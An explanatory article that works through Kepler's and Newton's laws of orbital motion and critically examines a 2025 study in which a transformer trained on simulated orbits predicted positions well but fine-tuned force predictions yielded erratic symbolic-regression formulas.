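# Transformers that predict planetary orbits without learning Newton's law of gravity

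## What did Kepler and Newton explain, and what is a sequence model?

Johannes Kepler's laws, published between 1609 and 1621, describe the shape of a planet's orbit, how the planet's speed changes along it, and how the length of the planet's year depends on its distance from the sun. Isaac Newton's laws of 1687 describe the force that produces those orbits, and they also apply to cannonballs, tides and spacecraft. Someone who knows only Kepler's laws can forecast next year's position of Mars very well but can't calculate the sun's pull on it.

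Machine learning has a similar distinction. A sequence model is a program that predicts the next item in a series. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained such a model on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but the forces it produced after further training did not fit any sensible law of gravity.

### Kepler's laws

Kepler worked from observations that the astronomer Tycho Brahe had collected over many years. Christian (2010), in *Few-Body Problems*, a textbook chapter on simulating orbits, gives the three laws in their modern form, which amounts to this:

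1. A planet's path is an ellipse, and the sun sits at one of its two foci.
2. If one draws a line from the sun to the planet, the area that this line sweeps over is the same in every week of the orbit, so a planet moves faster when it is closer to the sun.
3. The ratio T²/a³ is the same for every planet, where T is the time for one orbit (the period) and a is the semi-major axis, half the longest diameter of the ellipse.

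The foci are two fixed points inside the ellipse, and the distances from them to any point on the curve add up to the same total. Eccentricity, written e, measures how stretched the ellipse is, from 0 for a circle towards 1 for a long thin loop. Most planets have nearly circular orbits, with an eccentricity of about 0.017 for the Earth and about 0.05 for Jupiter.

The third law can be checked using years and astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's semi-major axis, about 150 million kilometres. For the Earth, T²/a³ is 1 by the choice of units. Jupiter has a period of 11.86 years and a semi-major axis of 5.202 AU. The square of 11.86 is 140.7 and the cube of 5.202 is 140.8, so the ratio is 0.999.

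### Newton's laws

Newton's second law of motion is that force equals mass times acceleration. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and velocity includes direction, so a planet moving in a circle at constant speed is always accelerating. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force. Two bodies of masses M and m at a distance r attract each other along the line between them with a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant of nature.

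For a planet and a star, let r now stand for the arrow from the star to the planet and |r| for its length. The force on the planet points back along the arrow:

force = −G M m r / |r|³

The cube in the denominator is still an inverse-square law, because the arrow in the numerator contributes one factor of distance. The sun is about 330,000 times as heavy as the Earth, so one can treat it as standing still. Setting the force equal to m times the acceleration, and cancelling m on both sides, gives the formula for a light planet:

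acceleration = −G M r / |r|³

The planet's own mass cancels out of the equation for its acceleration, so two light planets of different mass that start at the same place with the same velocity follow the same path, even though the force on the heavier one is larger.

Kepler's third law now follows in a few lines for a circular orbit, where r can go back to being a plain distance. A body moving at speed v round a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. Gravity supplies that acceleration, so v²/r = GM/r², and therefore v² = GM/r. The period is the circumference divided by the speed, T = 2πr/v. Squaring it and substituting for v² gives

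T² = (4π²/GM) r³

The same result holds for ellipses, with the semi-major axis in place of the radius. Kepler's ratio therefore depends only on the mass of the star, and it would be half as large around a star twice as heavy as the sun. In units of years and AU, the ratio is 1 for the sun, so the sun's GM is 4π², or about 39.5.

Of the other two laws, the one that says a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times holds because the force points at the sun, whatever its strength. The law of elliptical orbits depends on the force falling off as the square of the distance. Christian sets an exercise in which the force falls off as the distance to the power 2.05 instead, and the planet moves on an ellipse that slowly rotates.

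### Two ways to predict the next position

A planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1 AU around a star like the sun, and we record its position once a week with the star at the origin. In AU, the first position is (1.0000, 0.0000) and the second is (0.9928, 0.1201). The task is to predict the third.

One method, the Keplerian solution, uses neither force nor mass. It fits an ellipse to the recorded positions and continues along it. On any ellipse with a focus at the origin, a point (x, y) at distance d from the star satisfies d = p − Ax − By for some constants p, A and B, so three exact positions are enough to find all three constants. By Kepler's second law, the area swept between two recorded positions, as a share of the whole ellipse, gives the period. It also gives the further area that the line from the star will sweep before the next position, which determines where the planet will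 be. To find that point, a computer solves Kepler's equation, M = E − e sin E, where M is an angle that grows steadily with time and E is an angle that fixes the planet's place on the ellipse. No simple formula gives E from M, so the computer finds it by successive approximation. The calculation is much simpler for a planet on a circle, which moves through the same angle each week, here 6.9 degrees, and at 13.8 degrees will be at (0.9711, 0.2385).

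The Newtonian solution computes the acceleration and steps forward. The American Mathematical Society's *Celestial Mechanics on a Graphing Calculator* describes the cycle. Velocity times a short time interval gives the change in position, acceleration times the same interval gives the change in velocity, and the calculation then starts again from the new position and velocity. Wanner (2010), in *Kepler, Newton and numerical analysis*, shows that this works much better if one updates the velocity with the force at the new position instead of the old one, a version that already appears in Newton's *Principia*. With two recorded positions a time h apart, it comes to

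next position = 2 × latest position − previous position + h² × acceleration at the latest position

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, which takes the example planet to (0.9855, 0.2403). The last term is gravity. When h is one week, it pulls the planet 0.0145 AU towards the star, to (0.9711, 0.2385). This is about 2,600 kilometres from the true position, which is tiny compared with the size of the orbit.

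This second method needs short intervals and a value for GM, which the predictor must either know or estimate from earlier positions. If the recorded positions are half a year apart, the formula puts the example planet 6.9 AU from the star, when it has actually returned to 1 AU. The predictor has to divide a gap that long into many small steps. In the orbit data, Vafa and colleagues recorded positions weekly in half of their simulated solar systems and every six months in the other half.

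For one light planet and one star, the two methods agree, apart from the small error from stepping. When several heavy bodies pull on one another, their paths are no longer exact ellipses, and in general no explicit formula gives their positions, but the stepping method still works.

### An orbit as a sequence of tokens

Language models process text as a series of discrete symbols called tokens. A coordinate is a continuous number, so Vafa and colleagues divided the range from −50 to 50 AU into about 7,000 bins for each coordinate and recorded which bin each value fell into. One position then takes two tokens, one for x and one for y. A bin is about 0.0143 AU wide, or 2.1 million kilometres. If one numbers the bins upward from zero at −50 AU, the three weekly positions of the example planet become

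3570, 3500, 3569, 3508, 3567, 3516

and the task is to produce the last two numbers from the first four. The straight-line guess without gravity would give 3568 and 3516. It misses by a single bin.

The model that does this job is a transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Researchers call these internal lists activations. In every layer, an operation called attention adds to each token's list a weighted average of the lists of earlier tokens. The network computes the weights from the lists themselves, so a position far back in the sequence can get a large weight when it is useful. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every possible next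 token. Its context length is the number of past positions it can use for the prediction. The Newtonian formula above needs at least two positions, while a long context provides enough positions to fit an ellipse.

The network is trained to predict the next token. The training program feeds it a real sequence, checks what probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 when the correct token had a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 when it had a probability of 0.01. For orbits, the program scores only the prediction of the next coordinate and never supplies a force or a formula.

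Pre-training is the first and by far the largest training run. Fine-tuning is further training of the same network, starting from its pre-trained parameters, on a small dataset for a new task. For the example planet, the input could still be the sequence of positions, while the desired output changes from the next position to the force on the planet at each moment. A foundation model is a model that researchers pre-train once and then fine-tune for many tasks. They hope that what the network learns in pre-training will help with each new task. If the network already computes something like gravity to predict positions, a few examples of forces should be enough for it to learn to predict them.

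### What a few examples leave open

A few examples alone never determine a rule. Suppose a learner is given the acceleration towards the sun at two distances, 39.5 AU per year squared at 1 AU and 1.46 at 5.2 AU, and must predict the value at 3 AU. A straight line through the two points gives 21.4, while an inverse-square curve gives 4.4. Both fit the data exactly, so the prediction depends on which kind of function the learner tends to produce when many fit. This tendency is called its inductive bias.

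Every learning method has an inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues base their approach on the no-free-lunch theorem, a 1996 result by David Wolpert. Loosely put, if any function could have generated the data, no learning method does better than another on average. A method can be good only for the functions it tends towards when it extrapolates. A physicist who knows Newton's laws has a strong and useful bias about orbits, and the researchers wanted to find out whether pre-training on orbits gives a transformer the same bias.

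A linear probe examines a model's activations rather than its answers. The researcher collects activations from many orbits and looks for a weighted sum of them that reproduces some quantity, such as the force on the planet. If the same weighted sum also works on orbits left out of the fit, the activations contain the quantity in an easily readable form. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) applies probes to transformers trained on orbits, looking for quantities that describe the ellipse and for the components of the gravitational force. Several descriptions of the same orbit may be readable from the activations at once, and a probe cannot show which one the model uses. Vafa and colleagues give this known weakness as one reason for choosing another method.

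Symbolic regression finds a formula that fits a table of numbers. Ordinary regression adjusts the coefficients of an equation whose form is fixed in advance. Symbolic regression also searches over the form, combining operations such as addition, division, powers and sines, and it favours short expressions that fit well. Accelerations of 39.5 at 1 AU, 17.0 at 1.523 AU (the distance of Mars) and 1.46 at 5.202 AU should lead it to 39.5/r². The search will return some formula for almost any table, including a table of bad predictions, so a strange formula may reflect only errors in the numbers.

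### The question of 2025

Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, of Harvard and MIT, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has also learned the law that generates them. To test this, they used the idea of a world model, which consists of a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one state, such that the correct output depends only on that state. For an orbit, the Newtonian state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Two recorded sequences that lead to the same state must continue in the same way and have the same forces.

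Kepler's and Newton's models did equally well on the original task. Vafa described the difference between them in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an article about the work: "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks." Vafa also said the team was asking whether existing models had made the step from prediction to a world model, not whether they ever could.

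A high score on next-position prediction doesn't show whether a transformer has learned Newton's law. The model could predict well by extending the planet's ellipse, by using its acceleration to update its velocity and position, or by some method no physicist has written down. The researchers therefore had to test the trained model on a different task, predicting the force on the planet, where knowing the path and knowing the law lead to different answers.

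## How well did the transformer predict orbits?

Vafa and colleagues generated all of their orbits by computer, so they knew the exact masses and velocities behind every recorded position. Each training sequence describes a separate solar system with a single star. The program drew properties of each system at random, from ranges wide enough to include our own solar system.

| Quantity | Random draw | For comparison |
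|---|---|---|
| Planets per star | 1 to 10 | 8 around the sun |
| Semi-major axis | 0.3 to 42 AU, evenly spread | Mercury 0.39, Neptune 30 |
| Eccentricity | Beta distribution, average 0.22 | Earth 0.017, Jupiter 0.05 |
| Planet mass | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ solar masses, each factor of ten equally likely | Mercury 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, Jupiter 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Star mass | 0.5 to 5 solar masses, evenly spread | 1 for the sun |

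The eccentricities come from David Kipping's *Parametrizing the exoplanet eccentricity distribution with the Beta distribution* (2013), which fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the eccentricities of exoplanets (planets of other stars). With the parameters that Vafa and colleagues used, about one planet in ten has an eccentricity above 0.5. At 0.5, a planet's greatest distance from its star is three times its smallest, so many of the simulated orbits are far more stretched than those of the planets in our solar system. They may still be slightly too round. Kipping's separate fit for exoplanets with periods above 382 days, which *A long-period substellar object exhibiting a single transit in Kepler* (2021) uses, has an average eccentricity of about 0.27, and more than 96% of the simulated planets have periods that long.

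The simulation leaves out the pull of the planets on one another, which Vafa and colleagues justify by the small masses of planets compared with stars. For example, if a planet is 10 AU from both a sun-like star and a second planet of 10⁻³ solar masses (roughly Jupiter's mass), the second planet pulls on it with a thousandth of the star's force. The pull would matter more in close encounters, and with up to ten randomly placed, stretched orbits, some will cross, but the simulated planets pass each other without effect. Every path is therefore an exact ellipse, and a planet's own mass doesn't affect its recorded positions.

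### Newton's laws or Kepler's equation?

Vafa and colleagues write in the main text that they simulated each trajectory with Newton's laws of motion, and in the appendix that they drew initial conditions and solved Kepler's equation. For one planet and one star, both methods give the same positions.

With t for the time since the planet's closest approach and n = 2π/T, Kepler's equation for the angle E is

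nt = E − e sin E

The planet's coordinates, with the star at the origin and the long axis of the ellipse along x, are

x = a(cos E − e) and y = b sin E

where b is half the shortest diameter. Its distance from the star is r = a(1 − e cos E).

To find the acceleration, one differentiates twice with respect to time. Differentiating Kepler's equation gives n = (1 − e cos E) dE/dt, and so dE/dt = na/r. The velocity along x is then −a sin E times dE/dt, or −na² sin E / r. Differentiating that expression in turn, and using the fact that sin² E + cos² E = 1, gives

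acceleration along x = −n²a³ x / r³

The same steps for y give −n²a³ y / r³. By Kepler's third law, n²a³ is the same for every planet of the star, and it equals GM. The result is Newton's formula for the acceleration of a planet much lighter than its star.

The argument also works in reverse, from Newton's law to the ellipse. For a given starting position and velocity, Newton's law allows only one path. If the planet is too slow to escape, there is an ellipse with the same start, and motion along that ellipse obeys Newton's law, so it must be the planet's path. The star's small wobble changes little, because the planet's path relative to the star is still an ellipse, with M + m in place of M. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* (2026) gets from the ellipse to the inverse-square law by geometry, mapping a circle onto the ellipse.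 *From Kepler to Newton* goes from the law to the ellipse numerically. It generates its own, smaller set of orbits by stepping Newton's equation forward with a very small error tolerance, and these orbits are ellipses.

So the choice of method does not affect the data. Kepler's equation gives the position at any moment without stepping through time, and the program that used it to produce the orbits did not need to compute a force.

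### From orbits to sequences

Each sequence holds 1,000 observations, each giving one planet's position at one moment. If a system has several planets, the program interleaves their observations. For three planets, the sequence starts with a special token for the time interval, followed by the first positions of planets 1, 2 and 3, then their second positions, and so on. The sequences contain no masses, velocities or forces.

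The interleaved planets share the sequence's 1,000 places, so a sequence covers less time when there are more planets. At six-month intervals, a sequence covers 500 years for a system with one planet and 50 years for a system with ten. At weekly intervals, it covers 19 years and slightly under two years, respectively. A planet in the middle of the ranges, 21 AU from a star of 2.75 solar masses, takes 58 years to orbit once. A weekly sequence therefore covers at most a third of that planet's orbit, and only about 3% if the planet has nine companions. Vafa and colleagues also tried a single fixed interval for all sequences and found similar results.

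The program then rounds each coordinate into its bin. The grid ends at 50 AU, which is too small for some of the sampled orbits. A planet with a semi-major axis of 42 AU and an eccentricity of 0.3 reaches 54.6 AU at its farthest point and can fall off the grid there, so the researchers must have clipped or dropped some positions. *From Kepler to Newton* describes a network that has separate sets of 7,000 tokens for x and y and predicts both coordinates of the next position at once.

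A bin's number is only a label to the network, so at the start of training the lists of numbers that represent bins 3500 and 3501 are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the grid. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours, and *From Kepler to Newton* found that its layout of space was still distorted after training.

Vafa and colleagues also tried using continuous coordinates with a squared-error penalty, but the bins worked better. *From Kepler to Newton* reports the opposite result on simpler orbits, with random noise added to the past positions during training. Training with noise helped the model learn to recover from its own small errors. Without the noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when the training set was large, which is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' result.

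### The training run

The transformer has 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each of which applies attention 12 times in parallel, and it represents each token as a list of 768 numbers.

The training set has 10 million sequences of 1,000 observations each, with two tokens per observation, for a total of 20 billion tokens. The researchers trained the network on the full set 25 times, or about 500 billion tokens, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. This is a small run by the standards of language models, but a very large one for a problem whose solution can be written in a few lines.

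### The scores

Vafa and colleagues tested the model on solar systems it had not seen in training and report an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation in the true positions the predictions account for, and 1 is a perfect score. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between steps compared with the size of their orbits. By the researchers' error figures, a program that always predicts the planet's previous position would have an R² of about 0.998, if variation is measured around each orbit's mean.

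The squared errors are more informative. To measure them, the researchers had the transformer generate orbits autoregressively, using its own predictions as inputs for later ones, so mistakes could build up. They compared it with two simple baselines, one that always predicts the planet's last known position and one that always predicts its average position on that orbit.

| Mean squared error | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
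|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | 7.53 × 10⁻² | 5.53 × 10⁻² | 1.39 × 10⁻¹ |
| Last position | 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.04 × 10⁻² |
| Transformer | 1.90 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.74 × 10⁻⁵ |

The transformer's error one step ahead is about 6,000 times smaller than the last-position baseline's. At 100 steps, its error has grown almost 2,000-fold but is still about 1,000 times smaller than the baseline's. The reported uncertainty on the 100-step error is ± 3.37 × 10⁻⁵, nearly as large as the error itself, which suggests that a few badly predicted orbits account for much of the average.

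Both baselines are weak because neither uses the planet's velocity. A fairer baseline would extrapolate in a straight line from the last two positions. For the planet at 21 AU, over a six-month step, this prediction is off by about 0.06 AU. Its squared error is about 340 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, but still about 40 times larger than the transformer's average error. Over a weekly step, a straight line is usually within about one bin of the right answer, so the predictions over long intervals are better evidence that the transformer has learned something about the shape of orbits.

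Vafa and colleagues describe this test inconsistently. In the appendix text, they write that they gave the model the first 50 steps of 200 held-out trajectories and measured its error 1, 5 and 10 steps later, against the last-position baseline alone. The table's caption gives a starting point of position 500, horizons of 1, 5 and 100 steps, and both baselines. The table's rows and columns match the caption. The starting point matters because a model given 500 positions has much more information about an orbit than one given 50. The meaning of "step" is also unclear. In a system with ten planets, 100 time steps from position 500 would run past the end of the sequence, so either the test systems had few planets or a step is one entry in the interleaved sequence.

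A second version of the results, for a transformer trained on six-month intervals, has errors of 1.04 × 10⁻⁷, 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ at the same three horizons. These errors are about five times larger than in the first version at one step and 100 times smaller at 100 steps. Both sets of figures support the claim that the transformer predicts orbits very well, but neither should be treated as precise.

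### How much of the error is rounding?

Vafa and colleagues list the errors without a unit. The unit cannot be squared AU, because the last-position baseline's error of 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ would then mean that planets typically move about 0.011 AU between observations, but the planet at 21 AU moves 0.044 AU in a week and 1.1 AU in six months. The errors make sense if the researchers divided all positions by 50 AU, so that coordinates run from −1 to 1. The baseline's typical error is then 0.54 AU, a plausible average over weekly and six-monthly sequences. This scaling is an inference from the numbers.

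On that scale a bin is 2/7,000 wide, or 2.86 × 10⁻⁴. A model that always chose the right bin, and gave the middle of the bin as its answer, would still be wrong by up to half a bin. If the true positions are spread evenly within bins, the mean squared error is the square of the width divided by 12, which is

(2.86 × 10⁻⁴)² / 12 = 6.8 × 10⁻⁹

for each coordinate. The transformer's one-step error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ is less than three times this floor. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), which trains other models on simulated planetary orbits, supports the calculation. It puts the error from rounding alone at about 0.000034 AU², which is what the same formula gives for x and y added together. If Vafa and colleagues also added the two coordinates, their transformer is only 1.4 times above the floor. The six-month version of the results is further away, at about 15 times the floor for a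 single coordinate.

The floor applies only if the researchers compared the predictions with the exact positions. In that case, the transformer's typical error in a coordinate is 0.007 AU, or about a million kilometres, which is half the width of a bin, and this encoding leaves little room for a better one-step score. The same rounding also blurs the slight bending of the path from which one would have to work out the force. If the researchers compared the predictions with rounded positions, a perfect model would score zero, and an error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ would mean that the transformer chose a neighbouring bin for roughly one coordinate in four.

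## What force law do the fine-tuned predictions imply?

In two experiments, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on positions labelled with the true force, then examined the forces it predicted for other positions. One experiment used both the direction and size of the force for the eight planets of our solar system. The other used only the size, in thousands of simulated systems, and produced the strange formulas.

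### Force arrows for the eight planets

The first experiment used eight sequences of 1,000 positions, one for each planet. The researchers labelled a random 1% of the positions in each sequence with the true force, which gave about ten labelled points per planet and eighty in all. They fine-tuned the network on these points for 10,000 steps with a squared-error penalty. They tried several learning rates (the size of the parameter adjustment at each step), and 2 × 10⁻⁴ gave the lowest error on held-out points. The network then predicted the force at the remaining positions.

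Before fine-tuning, the researchers rescaled the forces in each sequence so that the largest one had length 1. This changes what the experiment can measure. If r_min is the planet's smallest recorded distance from the sun, dividing GMm/r² by GMm/r_min² gives

length of the rescaled arrow = (r_min / r)²

and the arrow points at the sun. Both masses and G have dropped out. Over a full orbit, the Earth's arrow only shrinks to 0.93 at its shortest and Jupiter's to 0.82. Mercury, with the most stretched orbit, goes down to 0.43. For most of the planets the right answer is therefore close to an arrow of length 1 pointing at the sun. The rescaling also removes the comparison between planets, where the inverse-square law makes the largest difference, because each planet now has its own scale. What remains is mostly a test of direction, and Kepler's equal-area law already implies the direction.

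Vafa and colleagues present the results as drawings of the force arrows. They call the predictions poor but give no error figure. For comparison, they ran the same test on an oracle, a 2-nearest-neighbour model that receives the true Newtonian state. For each unlabelled point, it finds the two labelled points with the most similar states and averages their forces. It contains no law of gravity and works because the force changes gradually along an orbit. Its arrows matched the true ones well, so eighty labels are enough for a learner that knows the state.

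The transformer's failure is more basic than missing the inverse-square law, since even a rough force prediction needs only the direction from the planet to the origin. Its distorted representation of space may be partly responsible. *From Kepler to Newton* reports that the best linear prediction of a coordinate from the network's token vectors reaches an R² of only about 0.86, and both direction and distance depend on the coordinates.

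Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment and also got inaccurate force predictions. On 50 test sets, the fine-tuned network's forces had an average correlation of 0.05 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the solar system, the correlation was near zero for the inner planets and about −0.9 for Jupiter, which they interpret as a force pushing Jupiter away from the sun. They argue that fine-tuning caused the errors by overwriting information about distance and speed that the pre-trained network held.

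They list a learning rate of 10⁻³ for their replication, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues found best. This difference may matter because larger steps are more likely to destroy what a network has already learned. Their fine-tuning data also contain only one star mass, 1.0, and forces clustered around 1, as one would expect from rescaled solar-system orbits. The network therefore had to extrapolate well beyond its force labels for test systems with other stars.

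### Force sizes in thousands of systems

For the second experiment, the researchers generated 9,000 training systems and 1,000 test systems, each with one planet and one star, from the same ranges as the pre-training data. They had the model predict only the size of the force, because the force always points towards the star. They also dropped the rescaling, so that the star's mass would still affect the answer.

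They made the task easier in two ways. First, they took two random positions from each test sequence and added them, with their true forces, to the training set. The masses stay the same along an orbit, so only r changes. A learner that knows the inverse-square law can get every other force on the orbit from one labelled force F₁ at distance r₁:

F = F₁ × (r₁ / r)²

Without such a label the task would be impossible, because a light planet's mass has no detectable effect on its recorded orbit. Second, they tested on only 5,000 of the roughly one million remaining positions, choosing those whose states were most similar to states in the training set.

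The two labels per test system may have helped the transformer less than the researchers intended. The network doesn't receive them as input when it makes a prediction, so it has to store them in its parameters during fine-tuning. If every position in the 9,000 training systems had a label, there were about 9 million labels, and the 2,000 from the test systems made up 0.02% of them. In that case, errors on the test planets' masses would have contributed very little to the training loss.

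Fine-tuning again lasted 10,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step. The researchers then ran a symbolic regression on the network's predicted forces at 1,000 points drawn at random from the test pool. They did this for five separate draws, and called each draw a galaxy.

### How the search for a formula works

The symbolic regression used PySR, an open-source program. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR's method as an evolutionary algorithm with several populations of candidate formulas. The program repeatedly alters and recombines the formulas, favours those that fit well, simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants.

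For each point, PySR received the true planet mass m₁, star mass m₂ and distance r, together with the force the transformer had predicted from the recorded positions.

The researchers allowed two operations that combine a pair of numbers, addition and multiplication, and four that act on a single number: sine, cosine, exponential and inverse (one divided by the number). The list has no division and no powers, but it is enough to write the true law:

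F = c × m₁ × m₂ × inverse(r × r)

PySR measures length by counting every variable, constant and operation. This formula has a length of 10, or 8 without the constant c, and the search allowed lengths up to 20. The penalty for a formula was the absolute difference between its output and the transformer's prediction, with differences below 10⁻⁸ ignored. Each search ran for 100 iterations from each of three random starts. The researchers kept the formula with the best score, which measures how much a formula reduces the penalty compared with the next simpler one, taking the added length into account.

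### The formulas

The search found the true law for all five draws when it used the oracle's predictions, but a different formula each time when it used the transformer's. Vafa and colleagues give the formulas up to a constant factor, which the lengths below leave out.

| Draw | Formula for the force | Length | Behaviour over the simulated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| True law | m₁ m₂ / r² | 8 | Falls with the square of the distance |
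| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | 14 | Erratic factor times one that rises with distance |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | 5 | Constant to within 4 parts in a million |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | 6 | Jumps between 0.54 and 1 at tiny changes of mass |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | 7 | Jumps between −1 and 1 |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | 4 | Swings between 0.54 and 1 about 47 times |

The last column depends on which mass is m₁ and which is m₂. Vafa and colleagues mention the planet before the sun when they introduce the two symbols, and Internò and colleagues state that m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. So m₁ is at most 10⁻³ solar masses, and m₂ is between 0.5 and 5.

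In the second formula, 2.19 m₁ is then at most 0.0022. The cosine of a number that small is within about 2.4 millionths of 1, and the cosine of 1 is 0.5403, so the formula gives 0.5403 for every planet in the simulation. If the labels were swapped, the second formula would vary and the fifth would be nearly constant. With m₂ between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, e^m₂ lies between 1 and 1.001, and cos(cos(e^m₂)) stays within 0.05% of 0.858. Either way, one of the five formulas gives practically the same force for every planet, unless the researchers rescaled the masses before the search.

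PySR returned a constant in a roundabout form instead of as a single number. This can happen because of how PySR scores formulas. The simplest formula on its list has nothing simpler to improve on, so it gets a score of zero, and a longer formula that fits even slightly better scores higher.

The third and fourth formulas behave almost like random number generators. For a planet of 10⁻⁵ solar masses, 0.48/m₁ is 48,000. If the mass changes by one part in 10,000, this number changes by 4.8, which is more than a full cycle of cos(sin(x)). A force that depended smoothly on mass could not vary this way. The number 8569.2 in the fourth formula is an angle, equivalent to 5.2 radians after removing full turns. That formula is also negative about half the time, although the size of a force cannot be negative.

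Only the first and fourth formulas contain the distance. In the first, the factor 1/(1/r + m₂) rises from 0.5 at 1 AU to 0.98 at 42 AU for a star of the sun's mass, whereas Newton's force falls by a factor of 1,764 over the same range. The formula also makes the pull weaker when the star is heavier and leaves out the planet's mass.

Vafa and colleagues don't report how closely any of the formulas fits the predictions it came from. Judging by their shapes, the formulas probably fit little better than a constant would. They are evidence that the predictions are far from Newton's law, but they don't describe another law.

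### Five laws or one unstable search?

Vafa and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the differences between the formulas, writing that the transformer extrapolates "as if it constructs different laws for each sample". A popular account, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, drops the "as if" and says that the model "encodes different force laws" depending on the samples it was trained on.

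The network follows the same rule in all five "galaxies", whatever that rule is. The researchers' appendix describes a single fine-tuned network and one pool of 5,000 test points, from which they drew 1,000 points at random five times. They drew these samples after fine-tuning, so the sampling could not change the network, and each sample contained the same mixture of planets, stars and distances, apart from chance differences. The heading "galaxy" and the table's caption, which refers to a transformer "fine-tuned to different galaxy samples", misleadingly suggest five separate worlds or training runs.

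The differences between the formulas must then come from the search. PySR starts from random formulas, and on poor predictions many unrelated formulas will fit about equally badly. Which one scores best can depend on a few unusual points or on the random start. In principle, the formulas could also differ because the network used different rules for different kinds of planet. A short formula could then capture only part of the network's behaviour, and that part might change from draw to draw. The network would still have one patchwork rule, and the five formulas are not evidence for it, because the researchers did not divide the points by kind of planet.

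The oracle's success rules out some trivial explanations by showing that the operators, length limit and number of iterations were sufficient, and that 1,000 points are enough to find the law when the forces are nearly exact. The search is stable when the predictions are good, but this result can't show how it behaves when they are bad.

The oracle's task was also easy, because it copies forces from the labelled points with the closest states, and the researchers chose test points that had close labelled states. Planet masses are never above 0.001 while distances run to tens of AU, so unless the researchers rescaled the variables, a planet's mass barely affects the distance between two states. A neighbour could then have a planet 1,000 times heavier and a force 1,000 times larger. Since the oracle's forces were accurate enough to recover the law, many of its neighbours were probably labelled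 points on the same orbit, only a few steps away. Copying forces from such neighbours doesn't show that a learner could work out the forces from positions alone.

A more informative control would add random errors to the true Newtonian forces until their total error matches the transformer's, then run the search on five draws. If the search returned five different formulas with nested sines, the variety in the published table would not be evidence about the transformer. It would also help to run the search several times on the same 1,000 points, and to check how well the formula from one draw fits the points in another.

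Internò and colleagues provide something close to this control. They trained a linear probe to read the force from the activations of the pre-trained network, without fine-tuning it. The probe's forces had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones on the 50 test sets. They then ran PySR on the probe's output. The simplest formula they list is 1/(1/r + 1.16), which rises with distance. The next consists of three nested sines. The one they select as best is 0.1/r² plus a further term made of sines, which they regard as noise. So even when the forces were fairly accurate, the search returned nested sines and a formula with the wrong trend. At best, it found an inverse-square term with something else attached. (The formula they give for the fine-tuned network is the one in the first row of Vafa and colleagues' results, down to the constants, so it isn't an independent finding.)

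Symbolic regression can nevertheless work on neural networks. As Vafa and colleagues note, other researchers used it to recover Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, after building Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. *SymTorch* (2026) presents a software library that automates the procedure by fitting PySR formulas to the inputs and outputs of parts of a network, including parts of transformers. The method's success seems to depend on the network, or one component of it, computing a simple function accurately. The fine-tuned transformer didn't do that for force, and the exact form of a formula fitted to such a network carries little information.

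### Strong forces outweigh weak ones

The wide range of the forces is another reason to distrust the formulas. A sample prompt from the researchers' separate test with language models lists a force of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for a planet 27 AU from its star. This is consistent with a planet of about half Jupiter's mass and units of years, AU and solar masses, in which the sun's GM is 39.5. In those units, the force on a planet with a circular orbit ranges from about 10⁻⁹, for the lightest planet far from a light star, to about 2, for the heaviest planet close to a heavy star, so the largest force is about two billion times the smallest.

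Both the fine-tuning and the formula search penalised errors in the force without scaling them by the size of the force. The force on Jupiter is about 1.4 × 10⁻³ in these units and the force on Mars is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, so predicting zero force on Mars adds about the same penalty as a 0.4% error on Jupiter. This holds for the squared errors in fine-tuning and the absolute errors in the search. In the simulated data, the average force on a circular orbit is nearly 400 times the force on a planet whose parameters are all in the middle of their ranges, so a few heavy planets close to their stars accounted for most of the penalty.

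Whatever a network learned in pre-training, fine-tuning under such a penalty can leave it predicting the strongest forces passably and ignoring the rest. It can also produce a network that gives nearly the same small number for most planets, which would explain why the search returned a formula that amounts to a constant. Without a plot of predicted against true forces, one can't tell which happened. The search still found Newton's law in the oracle's forces despite their wide range, because a correct formula fits strong and weak forces alike. The search has to trade accuracy on strong forces against accuracy on weak ones only when the forces it is given are inaccurate.

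Working with logarithms would avoid much of this. A 10% error then costs the same for Mars as for Jupiter, and the law of gravitation turns into a sum:

log F = log c + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r

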